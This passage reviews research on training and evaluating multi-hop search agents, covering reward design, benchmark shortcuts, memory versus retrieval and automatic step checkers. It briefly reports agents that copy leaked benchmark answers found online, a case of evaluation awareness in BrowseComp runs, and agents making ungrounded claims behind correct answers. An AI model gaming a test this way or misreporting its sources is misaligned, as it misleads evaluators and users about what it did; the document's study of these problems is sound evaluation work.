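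With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PiCA averaged 42.6% exact match, compared with 38.5% for Search-R1 trained with PPO. Deng and colleagues reached 48.3% without step rewards, using the same model, seven datasets and Wikipedia copy. This suggests that PiCA's gain over an ordinary baseline isn't enough to show that step rewards are necessary. The two papers used different algorithms and settings, so the gap between their results doesn't prove that outcome rewards are better.

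Zhao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, though they didn't test StepSearch or PiCA. They trained an outcome-reward agent and three process-reward agents on the same 9,000 questions with the same code:

- Search-R1 rewards only the final answer.
- GiGPO compares actions taken from similar points in different trajectories.
- IGPO rewards a search for raising the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
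- Tree-GRPO splits a trajectory into branches and compares how they end.

They used three models and two formats for calling the search tool. Hermes is the format that two of the models had already learned, and the other is Search-R1's own. The scores are average exact match on five datasets:

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
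| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

The outcome reward scored highest in three of the five settings. In the other two, the best process reward led by at most 3.0 points. The format mattered more: switching it changed Qwen3-8B's score under the outcome reward by 7.1 points. Researchers who give their own method a more familiar format than the baseline could easily mistake the effect of the format for that of a better reward.

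### What each reward teaches the agent

Zhao and colleagues also examined how training changed the searches. At each step of a trained agent's trajectory, they asked the untrained Qwen3-8B to write a query from the same history. They then compared how many of the gold documents each query found, and how much its results overlapped with earlier ones:

| Reward | Searches per question | Gold documents found (trained, untrained) | Overlap with earlier results (trained, untrained) |
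|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.0 | 37.2%, 41.7% | 4.2%, 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.7 | 49.6%, 40.0% | 10.5%, 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.0 | 43.1%, 43.6% | 40.2%, 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.1 | 39.8%, 42.6% | 26.5%, 8.7% |

Only GiGPO trained the agent to write queries that found more of the gold documents. It also led to the fewest searches, probably because it gives more credit to actions near the end of a trajectory, which favours finishing quickly. IGPO rewards every informative search, and its agent searched more but often retrieved the same documents again. The outcome reward reduced repetition, although each query found fewer gold documents than the untrained model's query would have.

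When Zhao and colleagues raised the search limit from 4 to 32 in both training and testing, three of the four methods did worse by about 5%, and Tree-GRPO hardly changed. Their datasets rarely need more than eight searches, so the higher limit had little value and may have made training less stable.

### Questions the agent could not look up

The document collection mattered more than the choice of reward. Most of these studies use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Zhao and colleagues found that it lacked 295,331 of the supporting documents marked in the three standard datasets. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on at least one missing document.

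The outcome-reward agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. Every attempt was right on 831 of them, so they gave GRPO no training signal. The other 866 had both right and wrong answers, and training on them may have rewarded lucky guesses from the model's memory. Some answers may also have come from documents not marked as evidence.

Adding the missing documents before training raised the four methods' scores by 2 to 6 points on the same test. When the researchers instead removed the affected questions from training, the choice of document collection changed the scores by about a point or less. Restoring the documents also moved the outcome reward from third to first among the methods.

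### Training in simulated search environments

The live web contains far more evidence than an old copy of Wikipedia, but training on it is slow and expensive. One trajectory can require hundreds of searches, and search providers charge for each query and limit how many an agent can send. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, describe a late-2026 system from the Allen Institute for AI that trains agents in a simulated search environment instead. The procedure works like this:

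1. A research agent explores a collection of documents, starting from as few as 100 names or user queries.
2. It writes training questions and the means of checking the answers, using what it has found.
3. The software predicts the queries that an agent in training is likely to make, and downloads web pages for them once.
4. The new agent then trains by searching this local collection.

The team built three such environments, covering general web search, company filings and scientific literature. Local search reduced the average waiting time per trajectory from 186 seconds to 0.8 and search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. In tests on the live web, the agent's accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation.

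The resulting model, DR-Tulu2-4B, has 4 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a stronger model's trajectories. It averages 49.3% on ten research benchmarks, while the best earlier open research agent in the comparison averages 39.6%. It comes within a point of a general model with nearly 100 times as many parameters. On BrowseComp, however, it scores 44.6%, well below the 70.7% reported for the similarly small AREX agent.

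With the same training questions, the expanded collection of web pages gave better results than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents learn more when the evidence is available. Training with a weaker retriever also produced a better agent than training with a strong dense retriever, apparently because the agent learned to keep searching.

Chen and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can produce a capable search agent at a much larger scale than in the Wikipedia experiments. Their comparison doesn't establish why other runs collapse, because it varies the search environment and not the remedy for collapse. The collapse studies cover only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they can't show how often frontier developers have the same problem.

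### Stable training is not coherent reasoning

A stable training run can reinforce bad reasoning as easily as good reasoning, because an outcome reward is the same whether the model found the answer in documents or recalled it from memory.

Process rewards only partly address this. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO still derive their step scores from final answers. IGPO and PiCA reward steps that make the right answer more likely, and CalibAdv reduces penalties for finding the same documents as a successful trajectory. An agent could retrieve Bong's page, get credit for it, and still take its answer from memory.

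These studies measure accuracy, search behaviour and training stability, but not whether the answer depends on the evidence. Researchers could run the earlier test, in which edited documents give Bong's birthplace as Osaka, on agents trained from the same model with different rewards. If process rewards make reasoning more coherent, agents trained with them should change their answer more often than the agent trained with outcome rewards, even when all are equally accurate on the original documents.

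## Can a system be right without making the hops?

A system can answer a multi-hop question correctly without completing all the hops, and a score based on final answers gives it full credit. On the *Parasite* question, this could happen in three ways:

- Clues in the question. The words "in what year" show what type of answer to look for. If a test supplies ten paragraphs and only one gives the year of a World Athletics Championships, a system can answer "2011" without identifying Bong Joon-ho or Daegu.
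- Model memory. A model that learned the facts in training can answer without searching, or start by searching for Daegu.
- Leaked answers. If someone has posted the test question online with its answer, an agent can find the page and copy "2011".

### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

Within a year of HotpotQA's release, two groups showed that many of its questions didn't need two hops. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to read each of the ten supplied paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The system kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. It couldn't combine two paragraphs, yet it reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system they listed.

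One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in Congo protects. The intended first hop is to identify the animal as the bonobo, but only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it also gives the former name, pygmy chimpanzee. When the researchers cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1 F1.

People can use the same shortcut. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 82.1 F1 when one of the two gold paragraphs was missing. Others who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

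| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both hops are necessary | 27 |
| One hop is enough because the distractors are too weak | 35 |
| One hop is enough because part of the question identifies the answer | 26 |
| The question has only one hop | 8 |
| The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

Comparison questions were more resistant. On those that required both facts, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

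Better distractors didn't solve the problem with the 35 questions in the second row. When the researchers replaced the distractors with paragraphs that their model mistook for the answer, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on similar distractors. Adding more distractors didn't solve the problem either, since the model still scored 53.1 when the gold paragraphs were mixed with 500 others.

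In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used an even more restricted model, which scored each sentence independently of the others. On HotpotQA, it picked a sentence containing the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question is which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. A system is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group first, but the sentence that places the group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a system can find it directly. Picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so such a model could probably answer fewer than 57.2% of the questions.

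Multiple-choice tests offered another shortcut. When Chen and Durrett gave each HotpotQA question ten options, a model given only the question and options scored 68.0%, compared with 70.0% for a model also given the paragraphs. Chen and Durrett had selected the incorrect options at random, so many were probably easy to rule out by type, such as a person's name when the question asked for a city.

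### Testing for disconnected reasoning

These experiments show that a model can take shortcuts, but not how far an ordinary multi-hop model relies on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test that applies to any model. They call reasoning disconnected if a model can reach the answer from separate parts of the evidence without using one part to interpret another. For a question with two gold paragraphs, the test works like this:

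1. Remove one gold paragraph and ask the question.
2. Put it back, remove the other gold paragraph and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence.
4. If that answer is right, count the question as answerable without connecting the two paragraphs.

A set of n gold paragraphs can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, and success on any split counts. The *Parasite* question has three gold pages, so it has three splits. One split separates the championships page from the pages on the film and on Bong. If the model confidently answers "2011" when given only the championships page and the distractors, it could have skipped the first two hops.

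XLNet, a language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By this test, it could have earned all but 17.5 of those points through disconnected reasoning. A much simpler, older model also earned about 17.5 points by combining facts. On a stricter measure, which also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the older model by 14 points, but only 3 of them came from combining facts, so most of the apparent progress was not in multi-hop reasoning.

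The test measures what a model could do without connecting the evidence, which may differ from what it does when it has all the evidence. A model might be able to answer "2011" from the championships page alone, yet still follow the chain when it also has the other two pages. The 17.5 points are therefore closer to a minimum for connected reasoning than a direct measurement of it.

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a way to make shortcuts less useful. They give the model each question several times, once with all its gold paragraphs and again with some of them missing. Each time, the model must classify the evidence as sufficient or insufficient, and its answer gets no credit unless every classification is correct. A model that processes each paragraph separately has trouble detecting that one is missing. On HotpotQA, this method reduced the F1 score achievable through disconnected reasoning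 from 59.8 to 40.7.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The longer the chain, the more a model can gain by taking a shortcut instead of making every hop. If a model gets each hop right 90% of the time, it completes a four-hop chain 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Suppose it can also find the answer 70% of the time from the last hop alone, by matching the type of answer. That rate doesn't fall as the chain gets longer, so at four hops the shortcut scores higher, and training will tend to favour it.

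In building MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues tried to remove such questions before anyone wrote them out in full. Suppose they were considering a two-hop question made from "Where was Bong Joon-ho born?" and "When did Daegu host the World Athletics Championships?" They would apply two filters:

- They ask trained models the first question without any documents. If the models can answer it reasonably well, they discard it.
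- They hide the bridge entity in the second question, leaving "When did ___ host the World Athletics Championships?", and supply the gold paragraph with nine distractors. If the models still tend to find "2011" and the right paragraph, they discard the pair.

The second filter was much the stricter, and only 26.5% of second questions passed it, compared with 74.5% of first questions.

The distractors in the finished dataset are paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions in the collection, so each one looks as if it might hold an answer. The researchers also made sure that the training questions share no sub-questions, intermediate answers or supporting paragraphs with the rest. This prevents a model from learning that Bong was born in Daegu from a training question and reusing that fact in one of the others.

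To measure the effect, they trained restricted models on about 20,000 questions from each dataset. These are the F1 scores for answers:

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question with one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected-reasoning test | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

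A model that never saw the question could score 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 3.4 on MuSiQue. Without MuSiQue's filters, the single-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on it instead of 32.0. If MuSiQue's training and test questions had been split at random rather than kept separate, a model that never saw the question would have scored 69.5.

MuSiQue still contains shortcuts. When the researchers repeated the second filter with models trained on the finished dataset, about a fifth of the questions failed it. The lower scores in the table also partly reflect a harder dataset. Under normal conditions, the model used for the disconnected-reasoning test scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning earned it fewer points on MuSiQue, but still about 80% of its normal score, as on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

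The version with unanswerable counterparts is much harder to exploit, because a system must also recognise which copy of the question lacks evidence. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 on the ordinary test questions to 2.3 on these pairs, while the score of a model that could read several paragraphs fell only from 52.3 to 34.8. Stricter scoring accounts for some of both declines.

### Correct answers with faulty steps

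A well-designed dataset makes shortcuts less common, but it can't show whether a particular right answer came from sound steps. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examined this for Search-R1, the small research agent trained with outcome rewards. The researchers ran it with BM25 on 500 questions from each of the three standard datasets. A language model proposed labels for the errors in each trajectory, and human annotators used these to guide their own judgements. A trajectory counted as error-free only if its reasoning was valid and grounded in the evidence.

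| Dataset | Right answers | Right answers with no faulty step | Error-free share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.2% | 45.2% | 80.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.8% | 17.4% | 44.9% |
| MuSiQue | 11.2% | 6.2% | 56.3% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, counting only answers reached without a faulty step would cut the agent's score by more than half. The MuSiQue share is based on only about 56 correct answers, so its 95% interval, roughly 43% to 69%, is too wide to show that the agent reasons better on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

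The types of error also differed by dataset. The agent made claims with no evidence behind them in 11.3% of right answers on HotpotQA, 21.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31.0% on MuSiQue. It drew a faulty conclusion from an irrelevant document in another 29.9% of right answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 4.3% and 9.1% on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that about half of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are comparisons. An agent that gets a director's birth date wrong by five years may still correctly say which of two directors was born first.

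Jeon and colleagues call the claims without evidence hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up. When the final answer is right, though, the model probably remembered some of these claims correctly. The label identifies claims for which the agent had no source, whether or not they were false. The people judging the claims may also have repeated some mistakes in the proposed labels, since people often accept suggestions they would not have made themselves.

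The results apply to one small agent with one retriever, and can't be used to estimate the rate for a frontier model. A stronger model may misread documents less often, but it also remembers more facts, so it can more often skip a search and still be right. A comparable audit of GPT-6 Astra's correct BrowseComp answers would be more informative than a one-point increase in its accuracy.

### How much memory adds to a score

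The simplest way to check whether a model is answering from memory is a closed-book baseline, the score it gets with its search tools switched off. This score varies widely between datasets, even for a small model. In Sengupta and Wang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered about ten times as many questions from memory on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on MuSiQue.

Larger models can answer many BrowseComp questions without browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book results for six models, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they scored 73.0% and 69.8%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. The final scores alone would make the two agents look almost equally good at searching. Because these figures allow four attempts, they aren't comparable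 with the single-attempt BrowseComp scores given earlier.

Subtracting the closed-book score gives only a rough measure of how well a model searches, because searching can also make it miss questions it could answer from memory. A better measure is its score on the questions it couldn't answer from memory. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right without searching and 70 with it, including 28 of the original 30, then it answered 42 of the other 70 correctly, or 60%. Even this score may overstate how well it searches, since a model that can't answer the whole *Parasite* question may still remember where Bong was born.

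*LiveBrowseComp* also describes a test in which every supporting document was removed from the fixed document collection of BrowseComp-Plus. The agents could still search, but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. They scored 6.2% on average, while the same models scored 26.1% without search. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and do badly when they can't confirm them.

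That may be right, but the fall in accuracy doesn't prove it. An agent that relied entirely on memory would have kept its original answers and scored about 26%. These agents changed or withdrew many of theirs, so the search results did influence them. An agent may have behaved sensibly if it withdrew an answer because it could find no support, but not if it adopted a wrong answer from a misleading page. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so one would also need to know how often the agents abstained.

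The queries are further evidence that the models relied on memory. For every model examined, more than half the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document. In later rounds, the share rose above 60%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Sengupta and Wang found that a guess can make a good query. But it means the agents were often testing their own guesses rather than following leads from one page to the next.

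### Questions about recent events

A model can't remember an event that happened after its training ended. The LiveBrowseComp benchmark uses this to limit the role of memory. It contains 335 questions written by people, each depending on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from sources such as sports results, earthquake records and film listings. The makers left out major news, which a developer might add to a model through later training. Reviewers then searched for older pages supporting the same answer, and rejected a question if those pages could replace all its recent evidence.

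On the new questions, every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicted its rank on the new questions. A benchmark score that depends on both memory and search can therefore mislead someone choosing an agent to search recent or private information.

Scores may have dropped not only because models can't answer from memory, but also because new and obscure pages may be harder for a search engine to find. However, the paper reports that people needed about as much effort on these questions as on BrowseComp, which makes a large difference in difficulty less likely. Once developers train models on text from the period the benchmark covers, its questions will test memory again, so it will keep needing new ones.

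Another approach is to tell the model not to use what it remembers. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in a set of difficult test questions, allowing only basic common sense. The instruction is easy to add to any existing dataset, but a model can appear to follow it without doing so. It may search for Bong's birthplace because the prompt requires a search, but still answer "2011" from memory.

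### Leaked answers

A model may know the answer to a test question because it has broad knowledge or because the question and answer were in its training text, which developers call contamination. An agent with web access can also come across the answers during the test, since copies of benchmark questions and answers appear online. Questions about recent events avoid this problem only until someone publishes them with their answers.

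In March 2026, Anthropic lowered some of its BrowseComp scores after an improved check found more answers that models had reached in unintended ways. It linked the correction to its findings on evaluation awareness, in which a model recognised that it was taking the test. The check flagged 11 solutions from a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right, which lowered their score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic reported that the corresponding score for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

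The corrections are small, and the rerun shows that an agent that used a leaked answer could often have solved the question anyway. But they are a minimum estimate, because a check can correct only the cases it detects, and the original version had missed these. Developers can reduce the problem by blocking known copies of the answers and rerunning suspicious cases, as Anthropic did. Rerunning avoids slightly underrating the model by marking those cases wrong, or slightly overrating it by leaving them in.

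### When is it legitimate to answer from memory?

Making a model look up every fact it reliably remembers would be wasteful. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their test for disconnected reasoning is unfair to models that use remembered facts. If a model knew where Bong was born and correctly combined that fact with the supplied pages, the test would still count its answer as disconnected, because the model didn't need the page that gives his birthplace.

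*Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes WebDetective, a benchmark that blocks some shortcuts but gives credit for this use of memory. It has 200 questions over a controlled copy of Wikipedia. The software hides the name of each bridge entity until the agent has visited the page before it in the chain, so the agent can't reach a later page by chance. The benchmark also excludes any question that Qwen3-235B, a large model, could answer from memory or with one of the facts missing.

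An agent can still get credit if it skips a page. The researchers ask the model for the missing fact separately. On the *Parasite* question, they might ask it to complete "Bong Joon-ho was born in ___", and they treat that hop as covered if it answers "Daegu". This lets them distinguish an agent that already knew the fact from one that guessed.

The method still can't show that the model used the fact in its original attempt. Like the models with a compositionality gap, a model may recall a fact when asked directly but fail to apply it in a longer task. In WebDetective's tests, GPT-5 had all the facts it needed, from pages or from memory, on 158 questions. On about 18% of those, it failed to apply a fact it could state when asked separately.

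Answering from memory is reasonable when the fact is stable and well known, a mistake would do little harm, and the model's confidence has proved a good guide to its accuracy. It isn't enough when the fact may have changed, the user asked what particular documents show, or someone else must be able to check the answer. Confidence alone isn't sufficient, since Qwen2.5-7B made many confident errors on MuSiQue.

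In any of these cases, the system should accurately report where its answer came from. If it recalled from memory that Daegu hosted the championships in 2011, it can say so or search for a page that confirms it, but it shouldn't cite a page it never opened. A benchmark can accept the answer as correct but shouldn't count a remembered fact as a grounded step.

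## How can the steps themselves be checked?

A step check compares what the question requires, what evidence the agent had retrieved by that point, and what the agent claimed. People can do this by reading the trajectory, and annotators who did so found faulty steps behind many of Search-R1's correct answers. Reading is slow, so researchers have built automatic checkers, and some recent benchmarks include the correct intermediate answers.

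Whether a claim is grounded depends on when the agent retrieved the evidence. If an agent states in its first round that Bong Joon-ho was born in Daegu but doesn't open his page until the second, the claim was not grounded when the agent made it. A checker that compares the finished trajectory with all the retrieved documents at once would miss this.

### Six diagnoses of one step

GraphRail, a checker that Jeon and colleagues built, turns the question, the documents and the agent's reasoning into triples. The triples for the question contain blanks, like the incomplete triples that raised KET-RAG's accuracy. On the *Parasite* question, the requirement for the director's birthplace starts as (X, place of birth, Y) and becomes (Bong Joon-ho, place of birth, Y) once Bong's name fills the first blank. GraphRail looks for a triple that matches it in the documents and for another in the reasoning,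 which leads to one of six diagnoses:

| Documents so far | Agent's reasoning | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bong was born in Daegu | he was born in Daegu | grounded |
| Bong was born in Daegu | he was born in Seoul | conflict |
| nothing on his birthplace | he was born in Daegu | unsupported |
| nothing on his birthplace | his birthplace is still to be found | open |
| Bong was born in Daegu | no mention of his birthplace | unused |
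| nothing on his birthplace | no mention of his birthplace | missing |

The claim in the third row is true, but it came from the model's memory, so a test of grounding should label it "unsupported".

GraphRail uses a language model to extract the triples and ordinary code to compare them. The code gives each known field a similarity score and accepts a match only if the lowest score is at least 0.60. Suppose GraphRail is looking for Bong Joon-ho's birthplace and a document contains the triple (Bong Joon-ho, studied in, Seoul). The name might score 1.0 and the relation 0.5, so GraphRail would reject the match. If it used the average score of 0.75 instead, it would accept Seoul as his birthplace.

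Checking the question's requirements can expose an error that comparing claims with their sources would miss. If an agent picks the 1982 horror film *Parasite* and identifies Charles Band as its director, all the agent's claims match their sources. But the question also requires (*Parasite*, won, Palme d'Or), and GraphRail would label that requirement "missing" if no retrieved document mentioned the prize. GraphRail could still miss the error if the search had also returned a page about Bong's film, since both films have the same name.

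### Does it beat flagging everything?

To test GraphRail, Jeon and colleagues labelled 500 trajectories by hand for each combination of three agents and three datasets. GraphRail flags a finished trajectory as faulty if any claim is unsupported or conflicts with a document, or if a requirement is still missing. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that really were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty trajectories that GraphRail flagged.

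For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, GraphRail with a 4-billion-parameter extractor had 58.1% precision and 96.0% recall. GPT-4.1-mini, a small older OpenAI model used as an LLM judge, had 82.8% precision and 56.2% recall. Jeon and colleagues consider missed errors worse than false alarms, so they emphasise F6, a version of F1 that gives recall much more weight. GraphRail had the highest F6 in all nine combinations.

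But a checker can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. Its precision is then simply the share of trajectories that are faulty, which was 54.8% for Search-R1 on HotpotQA, and its F1 is:

(2 × 0.548 × 1) / (0.548 + 1) ≈ 0.708

This calculation is fair only if the fault rates come from the trajectories on which GraphRail was tested. They do. The paper describes a single set of labelled Search-R1 trajectories, and the reported recalls fit it: 263 of the 274 faulty HotpotQA trajectories is 96.0%. The same calculation for the other datasets gives these F1 scores:

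| Checker | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4 billion) | 72.4 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Flag everything | 70.8 | 90.5 | 96.8 |

GraphRail beats a trivial checker that flags everything by 1.6 points on HotpotQA but loses to it on the other two datasets. On F6, the trivial checker wins on all three. These measures are a poor guide when most trajectories are faulty, because they don't count the sound trajectories that a checker correctly lets through.

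The precision and recall figures also make it possible to work out how many sound trajectories each checker wrongly flagged:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trajectories | 226 | 87 | 31 |
| Flagged by GraphRail | 190 | 54 | 28 |
| Flagged by GPT-4.1-mini | 32 | 8 | 6 |

A better summary is the share of faulty trajectories caught multiplied by the share of sound ones let through, which gives zero to a checker that flags everything. On HotpotQA, GraphRail scores 0.96 × 0.16 ≈ 0.15 and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores 0.56 × 0.86 ≈ 0.48. The judge is much better at telling faulty trajectories from sound ones, though it misses 44% of the faulty ones. This comparison covers only Search-R1 because the paper doesn't give the fault rates for the other two agents, ReSearch and ReAct.

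GraphRail's rule probably causes many of the false alarms, because it flags a whole trajectory for a single bad match. If the checker wrongly flags one in five sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a trajectory of eight sound claims 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Some false alarms may also come from valid inferences that no single passage states. For example, if one passage says that Bong was born in Daegu and another says that Daegu hosted the championships in 2011, it follows that his birthplace hosted them in 2011, but neither passage says so.

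The scores are also per trajectory, so they don't measure how often GraphRail picks out the right step or gives it the right diagnosis. Accurate diagnosis is the main reason to have six possible diagnoses. Measuring either ability would require labels for individual steps.

### Using the diagnosis during a search

GraphRail can also run while the agent is searching. Each diagnosis triggers a fixed message, such as a suggestion to find more evidence or to reconsider a claim. With a 7-billion-parameter extractor, these messages raised Search-R1's exact match from 38.8% to 46.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 1.2 points on HotpotQA, and by 2.4 points on MuSiQue. ReAct gained 3.4 points on MuSiQue but lost 1.6 on HotpotQA and 1.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Jeon and colleagues think the messages fit badly into ReAct's stricter format.

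The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA is large for a method that doesn't require retraining the agent, but it may not depend on correct diagnoses. Jeon and colleagues compared the messages only with no messages, and a general reminder to check the evidence might also have helped. Sending the same messages at random would separate the effect of a correct diagnosis from the effect of a reminder.

### How far can an LLM judge be trusted?

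GPT-4.1-mini rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed many faulty trajectories. It caught 56% to 62% of those from Search-R1, 32% to 46% from ReSearch and 38% to 47% from ReAct. Two judges built to check retrieved text, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, usually caught more but raised more false alarms. None of the three judges is close to a frontier model, so a better judge may already exist.

A stronger judge can make the opposite error. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete search trajectories and asked it to predict, without using its own knowledge, whether the final answer was right. Its predictions were correct 73.8% of the time, but it recognised only 47.5% of the correct trajectories. The two results show that a judge's verdicts need checking against human labels before anyone reports them as error rates. We can't conclude from them that larger models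 are stricter, because this task differs from finding faulty steps.

Judges seem much more reliable on narrow questions. When Sang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to map how evidence flowed through an entire trajectory at once, it found 3.9% of the links that people had marked. It found 89.3% on the same 50 trajectories when a program first divided each log into searches and results and GPT-5.2 traced the sources of one search at a time.

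### From a trajectory to a graph

The resulting system, SearchAtlas, turns each trajectory into a graph. It has a node for the question, one for each search, one for the answer and one for prior knowledge, Sang and colleagues' term for content with no visible source. An arrow means that one node supplied something that another used. The ideal *Parasite* trajectory looks like this:

| From | To | What passes along the arrow |
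|---|---|---|
| question | search 1 | *Parasite*, Palme d'Or |
| search 1 | search 2 | Bong Joon-ho |
| search 2 | search 3 | Daegu |
| question | search 3 | World Athletics Championships |
| search 3 | answer | 2011 |

If the agent had searched for Daegu before finding the name in any document, an arrow would lead from prior knowledge to that search. Another kind of arrow links a failed search to the search meant to repair it. When several earlier searches returned the same fact, SearchAtlas keeps only enough of them to explain the new query.

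To test the method, annotators drew 100 such graphs, containing 4,109 searches and 7,432 arrows. SearchAtlas's graphs matched theirs with an average F1 of 0.860, or 0.814 to 0.846 when three other language models replaced GPT-5.2. Agreement was lower for the arrows that matter most to grounding, at 0.769 for retrieved evidence and 0.758 for prior knowledge. The annotators' tool showed them candidate links, which may have raised agreement somewhat. Building a graph with GPT-5.2 costs about $1.88, which is affordable for an audit but expensive to do for every user's question.

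### Three diagnostics

SearchAtlas computes three scores from the graph. What counts as a good score depends on whether the question is a chain or a set of conditions that an agent can check independently:

| Diagnostic | Chain | Independent conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the support | share of evidence arrows leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | share of those arrows that go straight to the answer |
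| Use of the question's conditions | share addressed along the longest path | share addressed by searches that directly support the answer |
| Prior knowledge | whether it enters the answer directly | how much it enters the searches that directly support the answer |

The ideal *Parasite* graph has three evidence arrows leading to the answer, all on one path, so the first score is 3/3, or 100%. Suppose the agent then uses the name Daegu to run a fourth search, which confirms the year on another site. If the graph keeps this search as further support, it gains two arrows that are not on the longest path, and the score falls to 3/5, or 60%. An agent can thus score lower because it double-checked its answer.

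Sang and colleagues calculated the scores for 1,350 trajectories from five agents that each answered 270 questions. Three were open agents with 30 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two ran the software of one of these agents with GPT-5 or Qwen3-32B. They used the AUC to measure how well the combined score separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trajectory with a right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a wrong answer from the same agent, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged over the five agents was 0.840 to 0.856, depending on the set of questions.

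The location of the evidence mattered a great deal. On BrowseComp questions, counting the conditions an agent searched for anywhere in the trajectory gave an AUC of 0.459, no better than chance, while counting only those addressed on the main path to the answer gave 0.764. An agent may, for example, search for the Palme d'Or in one branch and then take its answer from another branch where it did not consider the prize.

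Much simpler measures also help predict whether an answer is right. The number of searches, pages and characters and the amount of repetition together gave an AUC of 0.775 on BrowseComp, compared with 0.855 for the graph. The graph's lead was larger on the other sets of questions. Some of the association between messy searches and wrong answers may come from question difficulty, since a hard question can produce both. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would remove this effect.

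SearchAtlas also predicted correctness more accurately than GPT-5.2 did when given the full trajectory (77.6% against 73.8%). Always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 58%. The comparison somewhat favours SearchAtlas, because Sang and colleagues set its cut-off for each agent using questions with known answers and made no such adjustment for GPT-5.2.

### When the process and the answer disagree

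A checker that predicts right answers isn't necessarily good at detecting sound reasoning. On one set of questions with independent conditions, trajectories that relied more on prior knowledge were right more often, and the diagnostic for prior knowledge, used alone, had an AUC of only 0.305. Remembering the answer helps an agent get it right, so a good test of grounding should sometimes fail a trajectory whose answer is correct.

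Sang and colleagues examined 100 trajectories in which the graph's score did not match the outcome. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong. One agent linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic without evidence. It then kept collecting facts about them, even though some contradicted the question. The graph looked well organised because the agent had used the question's conditions consistently, but for the wrong target. An agent that settled on Charles Band could get a high score in the same way.

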